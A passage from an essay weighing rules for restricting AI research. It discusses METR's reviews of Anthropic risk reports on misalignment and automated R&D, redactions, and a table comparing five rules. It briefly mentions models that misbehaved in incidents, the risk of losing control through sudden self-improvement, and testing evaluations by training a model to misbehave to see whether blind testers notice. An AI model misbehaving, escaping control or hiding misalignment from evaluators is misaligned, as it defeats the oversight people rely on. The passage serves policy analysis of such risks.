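METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its findings are the best available evidence on how well the rule works. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

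They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is central to the threshold rule, because a report of "low" gives very little information about the risk if the company would also report "low" when the risk was high. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

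An earlier review by METR (2026), in May, reached a similar result. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

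In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. A threshold is of limited use if informed people still can't tell months later whether a model has crossed it. The question is urgent because Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

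Outside evaluators' access has improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like that of employees and would publish its results. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Two of the rules conflict here, because withholding information that might accelerate AI also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model is near a threshold.

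In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues for publishing as much evidence about risk as possible. She finds companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Publishing the evidence would let rival companies copy methods that work and let outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

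In the clearest cases of restraint so far, people were reacting to what they had seen, not following the threshold rule. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later slowed some of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Reacting this way is better than carrying on, but it works only when the first visible signs of danger come before serious harm.

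### Are most restrictions a mistake?

Someone who has read the record of past forecasts could reasonably conclude that people should restrict very little research. Restrictions have definite drawbacks, and openness lets more people find problems and build defences.

If dangers are hard to forecast, assurances of safety are harder to trust, because a company that says its next model will be safe is making a forecast too. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, because AI systems might suddenly start to improve themselves. Conjecture argues that there is no good theory of which abilities are safe in which model, so an ability that is harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in GPT-4.

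Both points are right, but they do not cancel out. Someone who can't usefully forecast a particular project's dangers has to rely on the base rate. If that is 2%, as in the opening example, stopping the project makes sense only when the possible harm is more than 50 times the benefit. Most research falls far below that threshold, so the lack of a forecast is a reason to let it proceed. A project that might start a pandemic could easily exceed the threshold, and not being able to forecast its dangers would then justify caution.

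When the dangers of research are hard to foresee, how bad the harm could be matters more than how likely it is. The size of the worst outcome is often easier to judge than its likelihood, but people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any project. Karnofsky sensibly requires a plausible route from the AI's ability to the damage. That test would have excluded many vague fears, but it might also have excluded Szilard's in 1933, because he did not yet know which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

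### Which rules tolerate error?

The five rules ask people to foresee different things, and their mistakes have different costs.

| Rule | What people must foresee | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit listed directions | Which directions are dangerous, often years ahead | A harmless field stays closed, or a dangerous one stays open, until somebody changes the list |
| Review case by case | Whether a particular project is dangerous | Usually limited to that project |
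| Restrict publication | Who would use a known result, and how | A delay if researchers withhold too much; possibly permanent harm if they publish too much |
| Favour safety over capability | Which of two projects does more for safety | Usually little, though small gains in capability can add up |
| Test and stop at thresholds | Which abilities would be dangerous, and how to detect them | Little if the test comes in time, but possibly a catastrophe if it does not |

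Prohibiting research requires the most accurate foresight, so it suits only the few dangers that people can describe well in advance. Favouring safety research requires much less, because a funder who picks the slightly worse of two safety projects has still funded safety research and can choose differently next year.

A researcher can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. This is a good reason to withhold a result at first when the possible harm is severe and a short delay would do little damage. The case for permanent secrecy is much weaker, because if the fear was mistaken, secrecy also prevents anyone from finding that out.

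Thresholds can work even when no one knows where a danger will come from, but they depend heavily on good tests. People can improve tests much faster than they can improve forecasts of harm. A company can check its tests without waiting for a real disaster by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether testers who haven't been told notice. If they miss the problem, the company knows that its assurances about other models are weaker than it thought.
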